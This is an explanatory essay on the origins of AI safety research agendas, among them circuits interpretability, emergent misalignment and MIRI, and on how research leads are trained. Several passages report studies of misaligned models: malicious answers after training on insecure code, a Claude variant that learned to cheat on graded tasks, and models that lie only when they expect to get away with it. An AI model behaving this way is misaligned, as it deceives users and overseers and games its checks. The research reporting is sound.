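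In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the agenda as three deliberately speculative claims. The claims were that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They also gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. In one, they set all the weights by hand according to their account of how the detector works, and the resulting detector behaved much like the original.

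Olah had worked on machine learning for about seven years before that paper, and he has no degree. He says in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* that he left university to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. A $100,000 Thiel Fellowship, for people under 20, then let him work on anything he liked for two years. He began with 3D printers and pitched the project to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who told him that it didn't seem valuable but would teach him useful skills. Olah was annoyed but is now grateful for the feedback.

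After about a year, Olah switched to machine learning. Michael Nielsen was writing a textbook on neural networks in Toronto and trying out the material in seminars. For six months to a year, he treated Olah much like one of his own graduate students. Olah also wrote long, careful emails to researchers he admired. He got a doctoral place with Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning, but didn't take it up. Instead he spent two years as an intern at Google Brain, which was a team of about 30 when he joined. Many of his early attempts to look inside networks didn't work very well.

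In 2015 Olah's colleague Alex Mordvintsev altered pictures to make a network's neurons fire more strongly and got hallucinatory images full of dogs. Olah dropped his other projects to work on what became DeepDream. The images were a sensation for a month or two, but the attention did little to advance his research because he and his colleagues didn't yet understand what they had found. Over the next few years they turned the technique into a reliable tool for seeing what a neuron responds to. Olah then wanted his own team to pursue a particular kind of interpretability. He and his managers at Google agreed that it would fit better elsewhere, and he founded the team at OpenAI that produced *Zoom In*.

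*Zoom In* ended its introduction by inviting anyone to join the project's online workspace. An early forum post praised the paper's concrete, testable claims as something people might be able to build a field on. Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to help start Anthropic, where he again built an interpretability team. So the Thiel Fellowship, and later technology companies, paid for most of the work behind his agenda.

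Olah and colleagues had identified the main obstacle from the start, which was that some neurons responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a researcher has to untangle 25 possible connections. The team suspected that networks were fitting in more features by spreading them across many neurons, which they called superposition.

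Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes what followed in mechanistic interpretability. In 2023 researchers learned to identify combinations of neurons that stood for single concepts, and the field attracted tens of millions of dollars. By 2024 and 2025 optimism had faded. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, a supposed "God" feature activated on text unrelated to religion, and simpler methods usually did at least as well at practical tasks such as detecting lies. Google DeepMind cut back some of its work in the field in late 2025.

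In 2026 Nick Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In*, argued that he and much of the field had misread the original evidence. When he went back to the images for the cat-and-car neuron, which he had seen hundreds of times, he noticed within seconds that the neuron was responding to a V shape. In a preliminary audit of a large language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative signals separately. Some people at OpenAI called it a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers called it fine. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that neurons are easier to understand than most people thought but denies that anyone is about to solve interpretability. Dean Ball warns in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might be right about the breakthrough and wrong about what it means. If the audit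 holds up, it supports what *Zoom In* said about typical neurons better than it supports the superposition research that followed.

### Owain Evans: what models infer from their training data

Evans studies how language models draw conclusions that no single training document contains. For example, if a company removed every document containing a dangerous recipe from the training data, a model might still piece the recipe together from hints spread across thousands of other documents. Evans's group calls this out-of-context reasoning because the model uses facts it learned in training rather than information in the user's message.

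Evans came to the subject from philosophy. According to his homepage, his doctorate at MIT dealt with inferring what people want from what they do, and he then worked on alignment at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 he co-wrote *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. In 2023 he helped show that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". The following year his group trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. Evans had asked various alignment researchers beforehand whether models could do such things, and they had predicted failure for most of the results.

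The best-known result came out of one of these studies, in which his group tested whether models can describe their own habits by training one to write insecure code. When asked how well aligned it was, the model gave itself a low rating. Jan Betley and his colleagues followed this up and published *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. On a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, the original model almost never gave malicious or disturbing answers, but the trained model did about 20% of the time. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and it named Hitler as a favourite historical figure.

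The group also trained a control model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class. This model did not become broadly malicious, so the bad code alone couldn't explain the effect. The original model seemed to be learning something about the kind of assistant that would slip such code to an unsuspecting user. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the paper, Evans (2025) reported a stronger effect in a newer OpenAI model. He suggested that training rewarded malice in one area while nothing pushed the model to stay well behaved elsewhere.

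This agenda grew out of a series of experiments rather than a single manifesto, and other people recognised it as an agenda afterwards. Arb Research called emergent misalignment a new agenda that had quickly led to a stream of exciting work, some of it at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, helped fund Evans's group, which became the nonprofit Truthful AI. Filan (2025) introduces Evans as its research lead, while 80,000 Hours introduces him as its director.

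People have disagreed about whether the finding is bad news. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Yudkowsky and others saw some hope in it, because if a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones might make it good in general. In a 2026 study at Anthropic, however, the effects of bad training stayed within one kind of situation instead of spreading widely as they had in Evans's experiments. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task.

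Evans told Qureshi (2026) that his team is still trying to predict and prevent these effects, and to find out whether good behaviour spreads too. The group has also begun to study related questions. Evans's recent posts include one on models that fail to learn negations and a research agenda on secret loyalties.

### Murfet and Hoogland: how structure forms during training

Researchers usually find Olah's circuits in networks that are already trained. Developmental interpretability researchers study how such structures form during training, hoping to notice a dangerous ability or goal as it appears. Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s.

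Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Many settings may do almost equally well, and Watanabe's theory measures the volume of such settings around a good one. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, *V*(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. With a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², λ is 1/2, so making ε 10,000 times smaller makes the volume 100 times smaller. With a loss of *w*⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is 1/4 and the volume becomes only 10 times smaller. A smaller λ means a simpler solution, in the sense that fewer details of the weights have to be right.

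The theory also predicts sudden changes. Given *n* training examples, an ideal statistical learner chooses whichever solution has the lower value of *nL* + λ ln *n*, where *L* is the loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 60. The learner chooses the simple solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples, then switches to the complicated one. Developmental interpretability rests on the hypothesis that real networks acquire their structure in similar steps, and that researchers can find those steps by tracking λ. This may not hold, because the theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, whereas developers train networks by repeatedly adjusting one setting to reduce the loss.

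Murfet, who brought the mathematics, had a doctorate and more than a decade of research in pure mathematics, much of it related to algebraic geometry. He was working at the University of Melbourne when he and colleagues published *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* in 2020. Hoogland, who had studied physics, wrote a popular introduction to the theory for alignment researchers in early 2023. That summer he and others organised a meeting on it in Berkeley, and in July he and Murfet published *Towards Developmental Interpretability* with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden. Donors on the funding platform Manifund, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, funded the first stage of the work, and in October the group announced the research organisation Timaeus.

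Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, soon objected that the theory didn't explain why networks do well on new data. He argued that an explanation would have to show why the functions that are simple for a network are also the ones that describe the real world, and that λ doesn't show this. The group has replied mostly with experiments. In 2024 Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues trained a small language model and used estimates of λ to divide its training into stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then learned longer phrases, and later formed the circuits that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The stages matched changes in the model's behaviour, though the model was thousands of times smaller than those that companies sell. Timaeus was still working on the theory in 2026.

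### MIRI: a programme its founders gave up

Yudkowsky, who taught himself and never attended high school or university, co-founded MIRI in 2000 under a different name. He originally meant to build a friendly superintelligence but came to think somebody had to work out how to make one safe first. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes the 2000s as the period when writers on AI risk turned from speculation to formal reasoning with decision theory and probability. MIRI took this approach further than anyone else. Nate Soares, a former software engineer who became its director, and the mathematician Benya Fallenstein published its technical agenda in 2014.

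Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started from the idea that nobody could make a very capable reasoner safe without understanding what good reasoning is. The standard theory of probability, for example, assumes a reasoner who knows every consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. A program without time to calculate the trillionth digit of pi should give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten, even though logic already fixes the answer. In 2016, MIRI researchers led by Scott Garrabrant published an algorithm that assigns such probabilities sensibly. They proved that if traders could bet on mathematical statements at prices equal to the algorithm's probabilities, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

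This result, called logical induction, helped MIRI raise money. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research. The next year it committed $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had written a very favourable review of logical induction. But most machine learning researchers took little interest. Christiano told Filan that he thought there was about an even chance of finding an algorithm that would align something like deep learning, while MIRI was very pessimistic about aligning any such system.

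In 2017 MIRI also began a new line of work that combined theory with a lot of programming. It announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results private, so outsiders could no longer build on this work or criticise it. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the programme had largely failed, because Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research of any kind was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would now concentrate on persuading governments and the public to stop the development of more powerful AI. Later that year Garrabrant and the rest of the team working on the older mathematical questions left.

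MIRI decided that its mathematical agenda would take longer than the world had, though it didn't claim to have refuted it. Others still work on some of the questions, including Dovetail, a small group led by Alex Altair. MIRI's influence on people may have lasted better than its theorems, since many prominent safety researchers have said, to Transformer or elsewhere, that Yudkowsky's writings helped bring them into the field.

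### What the founders had in common

| Agenda | Founders' training | Where it took shape | Related work before the first full statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification and latent knowledge | Doctorate in learning theory | A personal blog, OpenAI, then ARC | At least 4 years, to 2018 |
| Circuits | No degree | Google Brain and OpenAI | About 7 years, to 2020 |
| Inference from training data | Doctorate in philosophy | Oxford, then a new nonprofit | About 8 years, to the papers of 2023 |
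| Developmental interpretability | Murfet: doctorate in mathematics; Hoogland: physics degree | A university and a new nonprofit | About 3 years, to 2023 |
| MIRI's technical agenda | Yudkowsky: self-taught; Soares: software engineer | Its own nonprofit | About 14 years, to 2014 |

The founders' formal training and supervision varied widely. Nielsen guided Olah closely for a time, and Murfet gave Hoogland's group an experienced mathematician, but Christiano and Evans were students when universities had hardly anyone who could supervise work on alignment. The founders did not need the same kind of employer either. Olah spent years at large companies, while MIRI was never part of one.

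Most of them did have several years of funding without pressure for quick results. Olah had his fellowship and a remarkably long internship, Christiano had doctoral funding, and Murfet had a university post. These years let them try things that failed. The agendas that made Olah and Christiano known came out of those failures or out of work they had only half understood.

They also combined skills that few other people had. Olah recommends doing this deliberately. He told 80,000 Hours that he was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but that for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining the two. Murfet combined algebraic geometry with neural networks, and Evans combined philosophy with experiments on language models. The same could be said of MIRI's researchers, who applied mathematical logic to questions about AI, so an unusual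 combination doesn't guarantee that an agenda will last.

Responding well to results did at least as much to shape the agendas as the original ideas, and may have mattered more. Christiano stopped treating his own scheme as a complete solution when he saw that it couldn't account for facts about the world. Betley and Evans followed up on a model's negative description of itself, which they could have treated as a curiosity in a paper about something else. Cammarata reopened a question he had helped to close. Decisions like these are the third part of Gleave's definition of a research lead.

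### Why other people joined

The agendas that spread fastest had plenty of work for newcomers. Anybody with a computer could examine a few neurons in the network that *Zoom In* described. ARC's contest had clear rules and cash prizes. Repeating the experiment on insecure code took a public dataset and a training run that a student could afford. Developmental interpretability was harder to take up, because few people in alignment knew any algebraic geometry, and its founders put a lot of effort into introductions, meetings and shared software. MIRI had also run workshops, but newcomers couldn't join its new work after it turned to secrecy.

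Striking results also helped start new agendas if other researchers could build on them. DeepDream was more famous than anything in *Zoom In*, but it made no claim that others could test. *Emergent Misalignment* reported a surprising effect that others could test, and within months other teams had reproduced it in smaller models and with other kinds of bad advice.

Jobs and money account for some of the rest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in circuit-style interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on language models at universities, wrote more lightly in 2024 that students need advisors, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. An agenda can therefore attract many people without being right, and interpretability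 kept attracting them while its own researchers were disappointed with its main methods.

Personal connections matter too. Olah met Karnofsky, later a leading figure at Open Philanthropy, through Amodei, who was then a graduate student. Amodei later wrote papers with both Christiano and Olah, and co-founded Anthropic with Olah and others. Christiano advised Open Philanthropy while he was working out his own agenda. Altair told Transformer that he finds it much easier to take on someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger. People who started agendas without such connections might have had to wait much longer for a serious reader, and some may never have found one.

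Histories of well-known agendas leave out the people who worked in similar ways but didn't found one. If, say, 200 people each spent five years on an unfashionable idea and four of them founded an agenda, all four would remember persistence as important, and readers of their interviews would never learn that it had failed for the other 196. Nobody has counted the people who had free time and an odd combination of skills but produced nothing that others wanted, so the importance of those factors is hard to judge too. Including MIRI corrects this only slightly, because MIRI was famous long before it gave up. Olah doesn't offer his own career as a model. Many people write to ask him whether they should go to university, and he thinks that almost all of them should.

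## Why do so few people develop a compelling new agenda?

Christiano worked on related problems for at least four years before he set out his agenda in full, and Olah for about seven. Gleave and colleagues think that gaining the skills of a research lead typically takes around five years, and that people don't acquire them by default. Explanations include the scarcity of good feedback in the subject, the way people enter the field, and the talent they bring to it.

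### Ten outcomes or 250 opinions

Gleave reckons that testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor can tell almost immediately how promising it is. At that rate, a researcher working alone and testing one idea at a time would see ten outcomes in five years. If she took a new idea to a mentor every week, 50 weeks a year, she would hear 250 judgements over the same period. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah also recommends asking a mentor to rate ideas, because he thinks researchers get only a few real tests of their taste each year.

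Both numbers are rough. Gleave's minimum for most people is an hour of mentoring every other week, which would give 125 judgements. A researcher working alone could run 120 half-month pilots in five years if she did nothing else. But all these figures are for single projects. Gleave says a doctorate leaves time to try two or more ambitious agendas, so even someone who uses those years well will get very little practice at choosing one.

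The comparison also overstates the value of a mentor, because it counts a judgement as equal to an outcome. Suppose a certain kind of project succeeds 40% of the time, but the mentor believes the figure is 20%. After 250 conversations, the student will have a very precise estimate of the mentor's incorrect figure. If she instead ran ten such projects and counted the successes, her estimate would be closer to the truth than the mentor's about two times in three, and further away only one time in ten. But if the mentor were wrong by just five percentage points, the mentor's figure would be closer three times in four. So the value of the mentor's judgements depends on how large the mentor's consistent errors are, and the student has no easy way to find out.

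Asking more mentors helps only if they make different mistakes. The experts whom Wen and colleagues recruited did no better than chance at choosing the better of two published ideas. Mathematical complexity often misled them when the more complex idea was the worse one, so a student who consulted several of them might hear the same mistake from each. Si and colleagues found that reviewers who saw only a written idea often made the same assumption, that the method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had, and they also examined the design of the experiments much more closely. A mentor who hears a proposal in a weekly meeting has only the information available to the first group.

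Mentors also give reasons for their judgements, and students can check those reasons. Gleave advises students to learn to predict the judgement and reasoning of as many good researchers as they can, including people other than their official advisor. He considers it a good sign when students begin to disagree with their advisor.

There is also some evidence that seeing more outcomes would help. On the full test by Wen and colleagues, the AI model GPT-4.1 picked the better idea about 52% of the time before training and 77% of the time after training on 6,000 earlier comparisons with known results. Past research evidently contains patterns that predict success, but a person who sees two outcomes a year will never see enough first-hand to learn them. The amount of feedback isn't all that matters, though, because the older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45% to about 54% after the same training.

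### Judging what would matter

Gleave thinks a doctorate in machine learning is excellent training for predicting whether a project will work and for making it work. But he thinks it does very little to teach students to judge whether the result would matter for safety, unless the people around them care about alignment. Academic rewards depend little on a result's importance for safety.

Some of the habits students learn may even mislead them. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research aims at good average performance, while alignment has to deal with the worst case. A lie detector that catches 99 lies out of 100 would make a strong conference paper. But if a model lies only when it expects to get away with it, most of its lies may be the kind the detector misses. A student whose reviewers look at average accuracy could publish several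 papers on detectors without having to think about this.

Experiments can't currently answer some questions about future systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual alignment research" for work that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily evaluate. Christiano's problem of the two reporters is an example, because no test on cases that people can check would distinguish one reporter from the other. The researcher has to rely on argument and on other people's opinions of the argument.

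Mentors' opinions may be especially poor in alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) describes much of alignment as fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If this is right, newcomers to conceptual research depend most on mentors for the tasks where mentors are most likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

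This explanation is weaker for empirical agendas. Betley and Evans needed only one experiment to see that a model trained on insecure code behaved badly elsewhere. Testing is also getting cheaper for problems that are already well defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tested methods against ten known failures for roughly $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. But humans still chose or built the tests used to score the agents' methods, and an agenda often begins when someone realises that a vague worry deserves such a test.

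### Trying to be an ideas person

Gleave says that people who want to found an agenda in a highly technical field rarely succeed by spending their time thinking about agendas. He thinks they learn to have good ideas by working on a variety of projects and seeing what fails. Strong engineering or mathematical skills let them try more ideas, though they still have to learn from each attempt. Olah likewise warns against waiting for the perfect problem or a brilliant insight before doing any research. He suggests helping with somebody else's project for a while, which is a way to learn a subject without committing to it for years.

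*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) suggests that a student who spends weeks rebuilding an earlier method learns what can go wrong in the code, and later gets suspicious when a result looks too clean. The paper warns that people who hand this work to AI agents may never develop such instincts, and will then be worse at supervising the agents. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by following students who do the work themselves and students who delegate it for long enough to compare them.

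The people whom yams and colleagues interviewed for MATS put more weight on conversation. They repeatedly said that Connectors, the conceptual thinkers who link experiments to theory, don't fully mature through study and experiments alone. Good ones know the literature well and regularly argue with many other researchers. According to the report, Connectors are also more prone than Iterators to cling to an early idea, so they need people who will argue against it. Learning this way is hard because the best people to argue with are busy and often work in closed communities, and the learner may produce little for a long time.

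Gleave and the interviewees disagree less than it seems. When Gleave talks about hands-on work, he mainly means empirical leads, and he too thinks that mentors and peers matter enormously. The interviewees were describing people whose theories often can't be tested yet, so a good objection may be the closest they can get to a failed experiment. On either view, someone who stays at home and thinks has little chance of developing a compelling agenda. Yudkowsky came closest to working this way, and even he had to gather mathematicians before MIRI had a technical agenda.

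The interviewees also thought it was extremely hard to recognise a Connector early. A few believed that a measure of general intelligence or a timed programming test would be enough, but most trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually spread over weeks. Having three experts each spend five hours with each of 200 applicants would take 3,000 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's full-time work. Few programmes could spare that much expert time, so some people who could have started an agenda are probably never properly assessed.

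Many people would like to develop a new agenda. MATS had many applicants who hoped to become Connectors, and yams and colleagues worried that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another big-ideas person, said the ideas would have to be really good, because many "idea guys" don't have very good ones. By this account, few of the people who want to develop an agenda have good judgement about ideas.

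### Joining is easier than starting

When Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, there was no alignment agenda for him to join. A newcomer today can pick from several, each with open questions, shared software and people who will read a draft, so someone who could start a new agenda may never have a reason to try.

Adam Shimi thought the problem had a more fundamental cause than convenience. He ran Refine, an incubator for new conceptual researchers at Conjecture, a London company that does alignment research. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he described three obstacles to original conceptual work.

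Newcomers learn the field from established researchers and absorb their assumptions about what the problem is. A student who learned alignment from Christiano might see every problem as one of supervising a model, and never ask whether to build that sort of model at all. Newcomers also overestimate what they need to know. Shimi denied that a good conceptual researcher needs to have read all the earlier work, mastered mathematics and philosophy, or trained in machine learning. Those who work on their own get almost no feedback, because most feedback comes from asking other researchers, whom a beginner usually doesn't know.

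Two of these obstacles, the lack of feedback and inherited assumptions, are hard to remove together. Gleave recommends a good mentor to provide feedback, but according to Shimi, newcomers inherit their assumptions from mentors. Shimi hoped to avoid this with generalist mentors who had no agenda of their own to pass on. Gleave, who expects every lead to know machine learning well, would also disagree with Shimi about entry requirements. Some of that disagreement goes away if Shimi is right only about conceptual work, where he argued that the field had more breadth than depth and that a newcomer could get far with a few key ideas.

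Olah has seen a milder version among doctoral students. Some twist their interests into something their advisor will like, and the compromise leaves them with mediocre research ideas. He thinks this can happen even when the advisor says they may work on anything, because it's hard to keep going when nobody nearby is enthusiastic. Funders and employers often favour established directions too, which adds to the pressure.

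John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is much harsher in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He says most safety researchers work on problems because they are easy and neglect the ones that might decide whether humanity survives, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. If he is right, newcomers learn to prefer work that already yields results. But people can reasonably disagree about which problems are decisive, and an easy problem sometimes leads to an important one. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment, for example, while studying whether models could describe their own habits.

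Joining an agenda may also be a good way to prepare for starting another. Most of the founders, though not Murfet and Hoogland, had first worked on other people's questions. Studies of other sciences can help show whether a long apprenticeship makes people more or less original.

### What mentors pass on

Scientists seem to resemble their advisors in how quickly they enter new fields. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) measured this by fitting each career to a rule in which the number of fields grows in proportion to *N*^β, where *N* is the number of papers. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics and computer science, had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers raised his number of fields by about 65%. For a specialist physicist with a β of 0.23, a doubling added only about 17%. Among nearly 88,000 scientists with known advisors, those with wide-ranging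 advisors tended to range widely too. Wide-ranging scientists also kept producing unusually disruptive papers (ones that later researchers cite without citing the work that came before) for longer, though they published less.

This fits Shimi's worry about inherited habits, although students may choose advisors who already resemble them. It also means a mentor can pass on the habit of exploring.

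*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Students who moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics had the most citations over their careers. Students who eventually overtook their mentors typically began in an area that was a sideline for the mentor, then added topics of their own. Very few students worked only on topics that were new to both them and their mentor, and the most-cited fifth of students were slightly less likely to do so.

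A complete break may be even riskier than these figures imply. The study included only people with long careers, so it left out anyone who tried something entirely new, failed and quit science. It also counted citations, and work tends to be cited more when an existing community already wants it. The founder of an entirely new agenda may have no such community for years.

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi tried to separate what mentors teach from the talent they attract. They grouped mentors who had similar fields, universities, publications and citations, and whose students seemed equally able. One mentor in each group would later win a major prize. Kellogg Insight's *What’s the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) reports that students who trained with the future prizewinners before the prize were almost six times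 as likely to become stars of their field. The most successful students went on to work on different topics from their mentors. Uzzi thinks the prizewinners' students had learned unwritten skills, such as how to find a question, and did best when they applied them to something new.

For the first ten years, however, the future prizewinners' students published fewer papers than the other students and had fewer citations. Anyone who compared the mentors after five years would have picked the wrong ones, and very few people in AI safety have been training researchers for much longer than that. The matching may also have missed differences in how well the mentors chose students, since a future prizewinner who was unusually good at choosing problems might have been good at choosing students too.

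A mentor's influence may also depend on the student. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, examined about 250,000 advisor-student pairs at American universities. Having a senior advisor was associated with more disruptive research, but only among students whose work was already at the disruptive end of the range. Among the other students, those with junior advisors produced more disruptive work. The average advantage of having a senior advisor was tiny, and it disappeared once Hong and colleagues controlled for how disruptive the advisors' own papers were.

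Combining ideas from several mentors seems to help researchers succeed, but having dissimilar mentors also seems to raise the risk of failure. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that biomedical trainees were more likely to get an independent post if they linked the ideas of two dissimilar mentors. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020), a study of 95,000 scientists, mostly in mathematics, found that those with dissimilar supervisors were more likely to train many students of their own, but also more likely to train none.

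### Is the talent rare?

The simplest explanation is that few people are good enough. *Author Impact* (2020), a review of ways to measure scientists, describes a model by Sinatra and colleagues in which a paper's citations are the product of luck, which varies from paper to paper, and a personal factor, *Q*. A scientist with a *Q* of 4 gets four times as many citations as one with a *Q* of 1 for an equally lucky paper. *Q* stays the same throughout a career, but we would expect it to rise if researchers' judgement improved a great deal with practice.

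*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that a model in which talent plays no role could also explain why some people have many highly cited papers. In this model, an improved version of an older one, scientists cite papers at random and copy some of the references in them. Even if *Q* is real, it could reflect what a scientist learned before publishing much, perhaps from a mentor like the future prizewinners Uzzi studied.

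Nanda, who has supervised many beginners, thinks people mostly learn research taste, though talent also plays an important part. His experience is some evidence for this, but the people he supervises have presumably had to compete for their places, so he mainly sees how training helps people who were already capable. He can't tell how many others would improve as much.

The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues also show no sign of a special gift for predicting which idea in a pair is better. The best expert on each topic was right 60% of the time. If five people had tossed coins for nine pairs of ideas, roughly the number per topic, the luckiest would have been right about 69% of the time on average, so the best experts did no better than lucky guessers. But the study had only 25 experts. If one researcher in a hundred had a real gift for such predictions, there would be a 78% chance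 that none of the 25 had it. Picking the better of two finished ideas is also a much narrower skill than founding an agenda.

Agenda founders could be rare even if founding an agenda takes no single rare talent. Suppose a founder needs strong technical skills, good judgement about what matters for safety, a mentor who tolerates disagreement, and the courage to leave an established agenda. If one researcher in five meets each condition, and the conditions are independent, only one in 625 meets all four. The true share is probably higher, because good researchers tend to find good mentors. If training doubled the number of people with good judgement about safety, it would double the number of possible founders, even if nobody became more talented.

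## Which kinds of training produce research leads?

An aspiring lead can look for technical skill, judgement about safety and a good mentor through five main routes: a doctorate, contributing to other people's projects, independent research, a fellowship of a few months, or one of the rare programmes that try to produce new agendas. Nobody has tracked how many people on each route become leads, so any comparison has to rely on how the routes work, a few alumni surveys and many individual careers.

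| Route | Mentoring | Freedom to try one's own ideas | Time | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | Often weekly, of very uneven quality | High after a year or two, if the supervisor allows it | 3 to 7 years | Most empirical leads had one in 2022 |
| Work as a contributor | Often close, mainly about execution | Usually low | No fixed length | Some contributors become leads, but nobody has counted them |
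| Independent research | Little, unless the researcher finds it | Complete | No fixed length | A few well-known leads, no count |
| Fellowship such as MATS | Often weekly | Depends on the mentor | 3 months, often 6 more | About 80% of earlier MATS alumni work in AI safety |
| Programme for new agendas | A generalist mentor, or other participants | High | 1 to 3 months | No radically new agenda from Refine's five participants by late 2022 |

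### Gleave's case for a doctorate

Gleave and colleagues recommend a doctorate as the default for people who want to become leads, though not for most people in AI safety. Someone who wants to be an excellent contributor will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team than in a doctorate.

Gleave argues that professors in the best departments, who have at least ten years of research experience, are comparable to senior team leads at the top companies. A student can get advice from one of them every week, and from postdocs and older students between meetings. Gleave also argues that the professor benefits if the student becomes independent, because other academics judge supervisors partly by how well their students do. Companies more often set their agendas from the top, so a manager has less reason to let an engineer explore.

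A doctorate also comes with three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, and a student with a relaxed supervisor can work on almost anything during that time. One benefit of the pressure to publish is that she learns to defend her work to machine learning researchers who don't already care about safety.

Gleave suggests that a student spend the first year or two working on other people's ideas, which needn't have anything to do with safety, and get detailed feedback from someone with time to give it. Meanwhile, she keeps a list of her own ideas and writes up the best ones in a page or two. She asks safety researchers whether each idea would matter, and other AI researchers whether it is feasible. Then she starts testing her own ideas, and only later tries to join them into an agenda. Gleave also recommends a reading group in which one member defends an outside researcher's agenda and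 everyone else attacks it. People find this less personal than an attack on the work of someone in the room.

He thinks the two main alternatives leave out part of this. Contributors rarely get to explore their own ideas, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR often have a set agenda and staff too junior to mentor well. Independent researchers can explore whatever they like, but they usually work alone, which he considers bad for motivation. They also have to find their own mentors, and he doubts that comments on a document every three months are enough. He thinks a year or two as a contributor can still be a good start, because companies teach engineering faster and better than universities do. But he warns that an engineer will take a massive pay cut, whereas a student who comes straight from an undergraduate degree will feel richer.

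### What is wrong with doctorates

Gleave accepts most of the usual criticisms of doctorates and says that they fall far short of an ideal training programme. He defends doctorates because he thinks the other options are usually worse.

Supervision is the most uneven part of a doctorate. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, by someone who left a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, describes the weekly meeting much less warmly than Gleave does. A supervisor with many students may not be an expert on a particular student's subject, so the student may not learn whether a project worked until long after finishing it. Gleave took his doctorate at Berkeley, where his advisor cared about good research and he had almost complete control of his time. Both accounts can be true, because the value of a weekly meeting depends on the supervisor. Gleave himself thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit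 is probably better than a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

His recommendation therefore applies to fewer people than the essay's title suggests. According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, an applicant needs roughly two papers, one as first author at a workshop and one as about third author at a major conference, for a decent chance at one of the top 20 machine learning programmes. People who meet that standard have already shown that they can do research. If many of them later become leads, the reason may be how universities select students more than how they train them.

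One reader of the essay by Gleave and colleagues objected that many doctorates teach bad methods, reward writing that sounds clever instead of clear, and sometimes encourage fraud. The reader thought almost any other job would be better preparation than working under a supervisor who does these things. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors but disagreed that they would learn more elsewhere. He replied that even a mediocre doctorate drills students in comparing a new method with a simple one, repeating a training run with different random starting values, and reporting how uncertain the result is. He often finds these steps missing from safety research by people who have neither a doctorate nor a close mentor.

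Those habits help a lead respond to results but don't help her think of an agenda. Another reader, with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, guessed that students usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. Over five years, at 50 weeks a year, that is less than two and a half weeks. Gleave's student, with her list of ideas and her reading group, would spend much more time on this, but she would have to arrange it herself. Gleave also notes that many students waste their freedom on safe, incremental work.

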